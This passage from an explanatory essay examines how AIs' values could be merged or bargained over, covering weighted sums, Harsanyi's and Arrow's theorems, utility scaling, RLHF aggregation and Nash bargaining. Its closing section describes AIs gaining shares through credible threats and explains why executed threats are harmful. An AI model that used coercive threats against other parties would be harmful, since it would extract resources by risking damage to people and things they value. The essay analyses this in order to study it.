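We can get the same result by rewriting beliefs as values. Alice could instead think red and green equally likely but care nine times as much about what happens if the cake is red. If we multiply her utilities by 1.8 for a red cake and by 0.2 for a green one, she values the bet at 0.5 × 1.8 × 30 = 27 and splitting at 0.5 × 1.8 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 20, as before. If we rewrite Bob's beliefs in the opposite way, the two have the same beliefs and different values, and fixed weights are enough. The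 drawback is that "Alice's values" now include her beliefs about the cake's colour.

Dai's suggestion remains unproven. The calculation is easy for one cake, where we can list every plan and every observation. But nobody has a complete version of updateless decision theory for agents that, like any real AI, can't work out all the consequences of their plans. Two updateless AIs might also commit to incompatible plans before either learns anything about the other. And choosing plans in advance does not help with the paperclips and staples, because a plan that includes a coin toss is still worth only the average of its possible results.

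Another difficulty arises if the AI is supposed to learn what people want. *Geometric UDT*, an online post on updateless decision theory, points out that learning values seems to require updating on evidence, which updateless agents never do. The post proposes a form of bargaining among hypotheses about what people value. Bargaining would then continue inside the merged AI, even though the merger was supposed to complete it.

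### AIs without utility functions

The argument so far applies to AIs with utility functions. A more basic objection is that real AIs may have no utility functions to weight and combine, because developers train current systems on large amounts of data and don't write a utility function into them. An AI may have no preference between some outcomes, its preferences may depend on the context, or its values may be so bound up with one another that nobody can state them separately.

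One common answer is that competition will force advanced AIs to behave as if they had utility functions. Consider an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. A capable AI would presumably avoid such losses. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) finds that this argument does not show that an AI must act as if it maximised expected utility, but he thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI.

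John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect exceptions. He considers a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. Suppose the forest AI and the city AI form such a committee, and they score forest everywhere at 10 and 0 respectively, and a compromise plan at 6 and 7. If the land starts as forest everywhere, the forest AI vetoes a move to the plan. If it starts under the plan, the city AI vetoes a move to forest everywhere. The committee isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would switch to whichever option became slightly better. Adding a small park to forest everywhere that raised the forest AI's score from 10 to 11 would change neither veto. No single utility function describes the committee's choices, yet no trader can exploit it through a series of trades that returns it to where it started with less,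 because every change it accepts leaves all its members at least as well off.

Wentworth argues similarly that a market's behavior can depend on past trades as well as the options now available, because each trade shifts wealth among the participants. An efficient market may be impossible to exploit and still not act like one agent with a fixed utility function.

In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth argued that such committees have a reason to change. Suppose the two AIs expect one of two offers, each equally likely. One would give the forest AI 3 units and take 1 from the city AI, and the other would do the reverse. If each AI can veto offers, they will reject either one and gain nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. They then behave like a single agent that weights their values equally. So a committee may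 come to resemble an agent with combined values if its members can foresee the choices they will face and keep their promises.

Dai replies that self-improving AIs will probably end up with utility functions or some other stable, explicit statement of their values, because this protects them from manipulation and gradual drift and makes coordination easier. Even without utility functions, he thinks they could negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor that embodied it. He expects this to be much easier for AIs than for humans, whose nearest equivalent may be having and raising children together. He also thinks AIs with simple values would have an advantage in both respects, which he considers bad news.

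The second part of Dai's reply is plausible, but it supports merging, not the equivalence claim. Nothing in the reply implies that a compromise successor would maximise a weighted sum. The successor may instead follow rules, protect certain interests absolutely or consult its makers' records when it is unsure.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can specify a complete utility function for realistic decisions. Even someone buying an ordinary product may care about its safety, price, sustainability, beauty and much else. Scoring the product on each of these and deciding how much each should count are both hard, and it is far from certain that the scores should simply be added. In the open world, so many variables interact that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the combinations. Heylighen follows the cyberneticist Ross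 Ashby in describing a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one number.

This is a good argument against writing down everybody's values and adding them together, but a weaker one about how AIs will behave. A utility function can score whole outcomes, so in principle it doesn't matter how much the parts interact, and an agent's choices might fit such a function fairly well even though nobody, including the agent, could write it out. A different problem arises if, as Heylighen holds, language models take their goals from users' prompts. Two copies of one model with different instructions may then have different goals, and we would have to assign weights to each use of a model rather than to the model itself.

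Experiments on language models give mixed evidence on whether their preferences are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single set of scores could account for the choices. In larger models, the scores fit better and circular preferences were rarer. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models expressed were highly unstable when the question format changed.

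These findings are compatible, because a model can be consistent within one kind of question and still change its answers when the question is asked another way. Forced choices also hide gaps in a model's preferences, since a model that must pick A or B can't report that it has no preference. Repeating the question after slightly improving one option, as with the committee's park, would be a better test for such gaps. The models in both experiments are also more than a year old, and choosing between sentences is very different from controlling resources. It is reasonable to expect some order in the preferences of advanced AIs, but the evidence is too weak to assume that they have the stable utility functions that a merger would combine.

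### Coalitional agency

Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* made a looser comparison between groups and single agents. He has since argued that a weighted sum is the wrong model of a coalition, even when every member has a utility function. In his example, Alice and Bob each value a cake in proportion to how much of it they get, which raises the same difficulty as the divided dollar. He adds that an agent that weights them equally is easily swayed, because the slightest reason to favour Bob makes it give him everything. Once Alice and Bob have merged into such an agent, nothing in it protects their interests separately.

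Ngo also doubts that the members would report their utilities truthfully, because someone who exaggerates how much they want cake will get more of it. He therefore proposes that coalitions adopt decision procedures in which each member does best by following the rules honestly. The simplest is "I cut, you choose". He calls the general idea *coalitional agency*, which treats an agent as a set of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate.

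Procedures of this kind can be wasteful. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes only chocolate, and Bob likes only vanilla. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes, the safe cut puts half the chocolate in each piece, and she may well leave half the vanilla in each piece too. Each then gets half of what they want. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would never produce this division, because both could have had everything they wanted.

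Critics of coalitional agency reply that two capable AIs would notice the waste and find a better merger, and that any merger they couldn't jointly improve would be equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of their values. Ngo answers that agents often don't dare to make the better merger. A married couple would be more consistent if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. He thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. If AIs can't verify one another's values, they too may prefer a wasteful arrangement in which each keeps some control.

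Coalitional agency is still only roughly worked out. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that the field lacks a good mathematical account of agents made of other agents, one that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of object. Without such an account, it is hard to predict what a coalition would do in a new situation. The weighted sum does give definite predictions, though they may be wrong.

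### What the equivalence requires

In its simple form, with one fixed set of weights, the equivalence claim requires all of the following:

1. Each AI ranks gambles over what happens in the shared world by expected utility, and its utility function stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts.
2. The AIs hold the same beliefs, so that they assign equal probabilities to whatever they may observe.
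3. They pool their information and choose one joint policy for everything they control, instead of settling each issue separately.
4. They can use a shared lottery, and they hold it before any successor takes over. They can do without one only if no lottery would improve on the plans already available.
5. They reach a Pareto-optimal agreement, which means that no one ruins the deal by lying or by holding out for more.
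6. They all carry out the agreement, even those who have lost a lottery or a bet.

A single agent can still replace the group if only the shared beliefs are missing, provided that its weights change as Critch and Russell describe. If only the shared lottery is missing, the AIs may settle on a compromise that does not maximise any weighted sum of their utilities. The first requirement, that each AI has a utility function, is harder to do without. AIs with no utility functions might still cooperate very well, but we could not describe their behaviour as maximising a weighted sum of what each of them wanted.

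## What would one AI with combined values need?

AIs that merge could bargain over how much weight each one's values get. People who want to build one AI for everybody have more to decide before it starts work: whose values count, how to measure them, how to put them on a common scale, and what rule to use to combine them. Using several compatible AIs is appealing partly because it seems to make these decisions unnecessary.

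### Whose values count, and how can designers measure them?

The designers of an AI that affects everyone can't consult everyone, so they have to choose a smaller group. Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers try to select members who resemble the population. Stakeholders might instead elect representatives, or delegate their right to give feedback to someone they trust, who could delegate it again. But somebody still has to decide who belongs to the population, and whether it includes places like the fishing village downstream.

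The designers then need feedback that people find natural to give, that reveals what they value, and that a training process can use. Few formats do all three well. Open comments are natural to give and revealing, but standard training methods can't use them directly. Sorting an AI's responses alphabetically would be easy for people and usable for training, but it would reveal nothing about anyone's values. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a language model to turn comments into ratings, though the ratings would then include that model's mistakes about what people want.

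Some people may have no settled preference to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which people deciding who should receive a kidney became indecisive because the choice was moral. More fundamentally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the content of human values and that some values may have no common measure. One resident might rank the wetlands above the orchards because she likes herons, and another because his grandparents are buried there. Their rankings are identical, but herons elsewhere would satisfy only the first resident.

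### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the designers do obtain a utility function for each person. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine these functions is a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version with these conditions:

1. Expected utility determines how good each gamble is for each person.
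2. The combined ranking, which the AI would act on, also follows expected utility.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, the combined ranking places it at least as high. If it is also better for somebody, the combined ranking places it higher.

The conditions also assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can score a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0 for both. Ann scores an apple at a, and Bob scores a strawberry at s. On the combined scale, giving each of them a banana scores 1 and giving each a coconut scores 0. We want to find the combined score when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

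Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails brings them both coconuts. In the other, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so by the third condition the two tosses are equally good. Because the combined ranking follows expected utility, we can write this as

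½ · V(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½ · V(apple, coconut) + ½ · V(coconut, strawberry),

where V is the combined score, with Ann's fruit first. Doubling both sides shows that the score for both fruits is the sum of the scores for each fruit alone.

Now hold Bob's fruit fixed at a coconut. Only Ann's fruit varies, so the combined ranking has to follow hers, and V(apple, coconut) equals a times V(banana, coconut). If we call that last number w, and call V(coconut, banana) v, the result is

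V(apple, strawberry) = w · a + v · s.

Harsanyi's result is stronger than the Polytope Lemma, which shows that any one Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Harsanyi's conditions apply to a ranking of all possible gambles, so the same weights must be used for every decision.

An egalitarian might object to treating the two coin tosses as equally good. The first leaves Ann and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, while the second always leaves one of them with the worst fruit while the other does well. This difference doesn't affect the proof, because neither Ann nor Bob individually cares about it. Harsanyi's proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

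Versions of the weighted-sum result hold under weaker conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the combined ranking violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a certain amount, the combined utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who can't rank every pair of gambles, and represents each person by a set of utility functions instead of one. Under a suitable Pareto condition, every way of picking one function per person has a matching weighted sum. So the values of undecided people can still be added, but an AI built this way might have several sums that recommend different actions.

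The theorem does not determine the weights. In the fruit example, w is the value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, which is the kind of trade-off the designers wanted help with. They can set w and v equal on these scales only if they already think that moving Ann from her worst fruit to her best matters as much as doing the same for Bob.

Harsanyi favoured impartiality, meaning that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. Impartiality leads to a single scale for everyone, but applying it requires comparing Ann's well-being with Bob's. Another difficulty, raised by the economist Amartya Sen, is that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. If each person's utility were the square root of their well-being, adding utilities would favour an even split over an uneven one with the same total well-being, as it did when the paperclip and staple AIs divided the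 universe. So a weighted sum of utilities can favour the worse off, depending on how utility relates to well-being.

### Arrow's theorem

Designers often have less to work with than utilities. If they know only how each person ranks the options, they face a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one combined ranking of at least three options. He proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

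1. It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. The combined ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everybody prefers X to Y, the combined ranking places X above Y.
4. The combined order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on their views of other options. Arrow called this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
5. There is no dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails.

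Common voting rules usually give up the fourth condition, and they can disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules elect three different options from the same ballots. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest majority (A over B) and B wins.

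Knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Sen showed that the result still holds if we have a utility function for each person but can't compare one person's utility with another's. If we can compare the size of people's gains and losses, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. If we can compare only who is better off, we can instead rank outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. So an AI with combined values needs some way to compare utility between people, and the kind of comparison available limits which rules it can use.

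### The problem of scale

Suppose two value systems score three policies as follows. The last three columns add the scores in different ways.

| Policy | System 1 | System 2 | Raw sum | Sum with each range set to 0–1 | Sum with system 2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 9 | **1.35** | 36 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | **40** |

Adding the raw utilities selects P, rescaling them to 0–1 before adding selects Q, and multiplying system 2's utilities by ten before adding selects R. No preferences change in any of these cases. For example, system 2 values Q as much as a 75% chance of R and a 25% chance of P, both on its original scale (0.75 × 4 = 3) and after the multiplication (0.75 × 40 = 30). Any positive multiple of a utility function describes the same choices, so the designers can't learn which multiple to use by watching how people choose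 between gambles.

Setting each range to 0–1 counts everyone's best option as 1 and everyone's worst as 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has questioned whether this equal treatment is fair. Someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would both score 1 when they got what they wanted, although satisfying the second person costs everybody else far more.

The 0–1 scale also depends on which options are on the list. Add a fourth policy, S, which system 1 scores at 0 and system 2 at −6. System 2's scores now run from −6 to 4, a range of 10, so its rescaled scores for P, Q and R become 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The totals are 1.6 for P, 1.5 for Q and 1 for R, so P wins. Whoever draws up the list of options can change the result by adding one that neither system would choose.

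People who understand a fixed scale can also exploit it. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters scoring a response from 0 to 10, with honest scores of 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater gives it a 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that rater thinks it deserves. Demski (2020) suggests in *Comparing Utilities* that the best strategy in the extreme is to give full marks to everything above some threshold and zero to everything below it. If people couldn't misreport their preferences, they would have a reason to acquire more extreme ones.

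Taking the median would stop the first rater from changing the result, since the median is 6 either way. But it would also discard much of the information about how strongly people feel, which was the reason for collecting scores.

Another option is to scale each utility function so that everyone's scores have the same *variance*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If somebody pushes all their scores to the extremes, their variance rises and the scaling shrinks their scores. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this method most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". If we treat P, Q and R as equally likely, the method multiplies system 2's scores by about 2.4 relative to system 1's, and Q wins.

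But the variance depends on how likely each outcome is, and the protection against exaggeration holds only if everyone agrees on those probabilities. Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, warned strongly against the method, partly for this reason. Demski did not fully follow Quinn's argument, but came away thinking the 0–1 scale was probably better in practice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

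Some disagreements come from ignorance and might disappear if people were better informed. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had more time to grow up together. It would act where these improved versions of people strongly agreed and hold back where they differed.

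In the valley, the orchard town might want trees on the flood plain only because nobody there knows that floods will kill the trees. An AI that extrapolated the town's wishes would plant on the slopes without having to weigh one town against the other.

Discussing *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2022) objects to the step that idealises each person because he thinks the process may be vulnerable to "negative attractors", although he finds Yudkowsky's later version less vulnerable. For example, each round of improvement might make a person slightly more confident in abstract arguments and slightly less moved by other people's pain. After many rounds, the process might settle on someone the original person would find appalling, even though every step could look like an improvement to the person who had just taken the previous one.

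Even if the idealisation goes well, people may still disagree. Two well-informed people can want different things from the same river. To act, the AI has to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes, and if it holds back whenever they differ, whoever already controls the water decides. Coherent extrapolated volition may leave fewer conflicts, but it has no complete method for settling those that remain.

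### The moral parliament

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a different procedure, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament and gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates trade support on matters they care less about for support on matters they care more about, and then vote. The person does whatever the parliament decides.

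Bostrom and Ord added a rule to protect small parties. The option with the most votes always wins, so decisions aren't left to chance, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. As a result, 51% of the seats doesn't bring complete control, and even a small party has something to trade. To build an AI for a whole society, designers could allot seats by the number of people who hold each view instead of by the probability that the view is correct.

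The parliament handles the choice between P, Q and R well. Suppose systems 1 and 2 have half the seats each. Without a deal, each system's delegates vote for its favourite, and they expect an even chance of P or R, which is worth 5 to system 1 and 2 to system 2. Q is worth 6 to system 1 and 3 to system 2, so both prefer it to that gamble. If system 2's scores were multiplied by ten, it would compare 30 with 20 instead of 3 with 2 and still prefer Q, so the delegates never have to compare one system's units with the other's.

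The main difficulty is that the procedure doesn't determine which deal the delegates will make. System 1's delegates might demand a one-third chance of P, with Q otherwise. This would be worth about 7.3 to them and 2 to system 2, no worse than no deal. System 2's delegates could make a similar demand for R. To predict the result, designers would need a theory of bargaining, and such theories disagree. Each system's number of seats also acts much like a weight. If system 1 had 70% of the seats, its delegates would expect 7 without a deal and would turn down Q.

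### What training on human preferences does

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models, usually without choosing a rule for it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives responses the scores that best explain those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as optimising for a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everybody's answers taken together.

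Gölz and colleagues show that, if nothing holds the trained model close to its starting point, RLHF selects the same option as the Borda count and so has the same weaknesses. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another response. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. If developers add a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and B gets 60 + 40 × 2 = 140, so B wins. Conitzer and colleagues point out that near-copies are much more common among a chatbot's possible responses than among restaurants or election candidates.

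Comparisons also carry limited information about how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues assume that a user with utilities u(x) and u(y), each between 0 and 1, prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how consistently people pick the response they like better. When β is low, someone with a weak preference often picks the one they like less, which shows that the preference is weak. When β is high, people with weak and strong preferences give almost the same answers.

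Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B by 0.3, the other 40% prefer B to A by 1, and each user scores the response they like less at 0. The average utility is 0.18 for A and 0.40 for B. With β = 1, A wins about 45% of comparisons, and training correctly favours B. With β = 10, users answer more consistently, so A wins about 57% and training favours A, even though its average utility is less than half of B's.

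Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. With β = 10, that population gets at most about a fifth of the best average. The Borda count's worst-case distortion is between roughly β and some multiple of β².

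Developers usually keep the trained model close to its starting point, which can make the worst-case distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with β. If they don't choose the two responses in each comparison independently, the worst-case distortion has no limit that depends on β alone. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted model. It keeps the worst-case distortion to about β/2 in both cases.

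These proofs concern worst-case populations and don't measure how far any deployed model falls short. They also assume a common scale, since an average of utilities between 0 and 1 is meaningful only if one person's 1 is comparable with another's. Even with a common scale, ordinary comparisons don't contain enough information to reliably find the option with the highest average utility.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the combining step explicit. Several people could rank each set of responses, and developers could merge the rankings by a rule chosen in advance, then train the AI on the merged ranking. Developers could instead predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, simulate a representative population, and combine the predicted ratings. Either method would let outsiders see and criticise the rule, although someone would still have to choose it.

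A few projects have asked the public for principles instead of comparisons. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across different opinion groups, turned them into a written constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias.

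This is encouraging about the practicalities, but choosing statements that different groups agree on leaves out the questions they disagree on most. The Meaning Alignment Institute, another non-profit, addressed such questions more directly in a trial with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked them what they would want an AI to consider when advising someone on a divisive subject such as abortion, and participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. But approving of a set of considerations is easier than accepting a decision that goes against you, and neither project asked people to agree on how to divide something when some of them would have to go without.

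### Would rough adding be good enough?

Armstrong has written about the theoretical difficulties of combining utilities, but thinks it is much more feasible in practice. When a commenter in the discussion of his company objected that combining values was intractable, Armstrong replied that one could put the utilities on a scale that wasn't too unreasonable, add them up and maximise the total.

P, Q and R lend this some support. If we multiply system 2's scores by k before adding, the totals are 10 for P, 6 + 3k for Q and 4k for R. P wins when k is below 4/3, Q wins when k is between 4/3 and 6, and R wins when k is above 6. The 0–1 scale gives a k of 2.5, and equalizing the variances gives about 2.4. If 2.5 is right, designers could overestimate it by a factor of two, or underestimate it by nearly as much, and still choose Q. With millions of people, random errors in scaling individuals would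 also tend to cancel out, but systematic errors wouldn't, such as those caused by one culture using the ends of a rating scale more freely than another.

But the raw scores, with k = 1, might also look reasonable to someone who had no reason to distrust them. They select P, which leaves system 2 with nothing when it could have had three-quarters of its maximum. The standard "not too unreasonable" must therefore be more exact than it sounds, and in a harder case the designers could not know how exact.

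Much of the example's tolerance for scaling errors comes from Q being a good compromise. Suppose Q scored only 3 for system 1 and 1 for system 2. The totals would then be 10 for P, 3 + k for Q and 4k for R, and Q would never win. P would win if k was below 2.5, and R if it was above. The 0–1 scale sets k at exactly 2.5, where P and R tie, so even a tiny scaling error would decide which system got everything and which got nothing. Adding scores with a rough scale works well when the values are fairly compatible, which is also when separate AIs would agree most easily.

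## Who sets the weights when AIs bargain?

When AIs bargain with one another, they set the weights that designers would have to choose for a single AI. The result depends largely on what each AI could get without an agreement. This is the *fallback point*, also called the disagreement point in bargaining theory.

### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how much two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that they know each other's preferences and can use lotteries, and looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

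1. The parties never settle for an outcome if another available one is better for both.
2. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the deal.
3. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally. Nash took this to express equal skill at bargaining.
4. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that includes it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the name Arrow gave to a different condition.

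Only one rule meets all four. If A gets d_A and B gets d_B at the fallback point, and a deal gives them x and y, they choose the deal that maximises

(x − d_A)(y − d_B),

the product of their gains, among the deals that leave neither below the fallback.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values what he gives up at 8 and what he receives at 20, so he gains 12. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he receives at 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other exchange gives a higher one.

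These gains determine the weights. A small change to the deal that adds a to Bill's utility and b to Jack's changes the product by about 5a + 12b. No available change increases the product, so none increases 5a + 12b. The deal therefore maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 5/17 (about 0.29) for Bill and 12/17 for Jack. Each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain.

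Doubling all of Bill's scores would double his gain and halve his weight relative to Jack's, so they would make the same exchange. Bargaining AIs thus avoid the problem of scale that designers face when they add utilities, but only because the deal does not depend on who needs the goods more. Nash's rule selects the same exchange whether the pen would amuse Bill or save his life, as long as he would accept the same gambles.

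Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different solution by replacing the fourth condition. Under their condition, if the available deals change so that B can get more than before at each level of utility A might demand, B shouldn't end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the fallback gives both parties 0, and they can choose deals worth (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or a lottery among them. Nash's rule selects 75 each. Now add a deal worth 100 to A and 70 to B. B can get more than before at every level above 0 that A might demand, but Nash's rule selects the new deal and B drops to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without pushing the other below the fallback. Here it selects a lottery worth about 77 to each.

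In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued against the third condition, symmetry. He also argued that the pure bargaining game Nash and others had analysed, in which nobody makes any moves, may not exist. His objection to symmetry matters for AIs because one AI may think faster than another or be better at committing itself in advance. Without symmetry, the more skilful bargainer can take most of the gains, but neither side accepts less than its fallback as long as both bargain rationally.

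### How power affects the deal

Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 1, and each values its share linearly. If they fought, A would have an 80% chance of winning everything and B a 20% chance, and the fight would cost each of them 0.1. The fallback is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. A deal saves the 0.2 that fighting would waste, and Nash's rule splits the saving equally, so A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. In general, A's share is

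(1 + d_A − d_B) / 2,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Anything that widens the gap between the two fallbacks helps A.

A's larger share comes from the fallback point, not from a larger weight in the usual sense. As with the divided dollar, every way of sharing the resources maximises the equally weighted sum, so equal weights alone don't determine the split. If the AIs merged and drew their weights by lottery, the bargain would set the odds at 80 to 20.

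When the parties value different things, the fallback point affects the weights. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical race between two groups to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems along with the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. The winner can impose its values on the future, and each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0.

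If the two sides are evenly matched, each expects a value of 50 from the race. The welfarists could instead offer to keep some of every species and remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this compromise at 60, so both would prefer it to the race.

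For a more exact calculation, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get a score of a, the ecologists can get at most 100 − a²/100. The table applies Nash's rule to this formula for two balances of power. In each cell, the welfarists' score comes first.

| Welfarists' and ecologists' chances of winning | No deal | Nash's rule | Weight on the welfarists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 | 0.55 |
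| 20% and 80% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 | 0.40 |

In Tomasik's own table for the uneven case, which goes up in steps of two, the bargain is at about 34 and 88. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives results within a point of Nash's in both cases, so the balance of power matters much more here than the choice of rule.

An AI can also gain leverage from what it can offer the other AI. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip AI has twice the power of a staple AI, so the staple AI would normally get a third of the resources. If someone finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples, the staple AI can offer to include some in return for a larger share. The paperclip AI may accept, because it can end up with more paperclips than it would have made from its two-thirds.

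The timing of the deal also matters. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people who bargained today might be satisfied with a modest amount of goods but might want ever more once they were very rich. A group whose power is growing also has a reason to wait. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would refuse an early compromise that offered too little.

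### Threats

If A can credibly threaten to lower B's fallback from 0.1 to −0.3 without lowering its own, A's share becomes (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 1. B accepts 0 because it is better than −0.3, and A never has to carry out the threat.

If carrying out this threat would also lower A's own fallback by 0.1, A would still get 0.95. Any threat that would hurt B more than A increases A's share if B believes it.

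Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to such situations. Each party first chooses a threat, and then they bargain, knowing that the threats will be carried out if they fail to agree. A weakness of this model is that each party must bind itself to carry out a threat it would later prefer to drop. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that this problem is much smaller when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Reliable contracts between AIs might therefore make threats more credible as well as making honest trade easier.

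Forethought explains why threats are worse than ordinary trade. If Alice and Bob trade, neither thinks the trade has made the world worse. But if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

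With perfect information, nobody would need to carry out a threat, but Bob might think that Alice is bluffing, or his AI might have a policy of never giving in. Suppose 0.5% of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and each unit does 20 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. If devoting everything to good uses would score 100, the threats would lower the score by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, wiping out the 10 points each side gained from Tomasik's compromise.

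The harm might be this large because some bad things are much cheaper to produce than anything that would make up for them, or because suffering counts for more than happiness. The total also depends on whether value has an upper limit, beyond which further good things add nothing. Forethought considers what would happen if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of future resources:

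| Moral view | Prospects after trade and compromise |
|---|---|
| Goods and bads form one total with an upper limit, and bads don't count much more than goods | A mostly great future is likely |
| The same, but bads count much more | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| Goods and bads form separate totals, and only goods have an upper limit | The future is probably worse than nothing |
| Goods and bads form separate totals with limits of similar size | The future is worth zero at best |
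| Value has no upper limit, and bads don't count much more | A mostly great future is uncertain |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads count much more | A mostly great future is unlikely |

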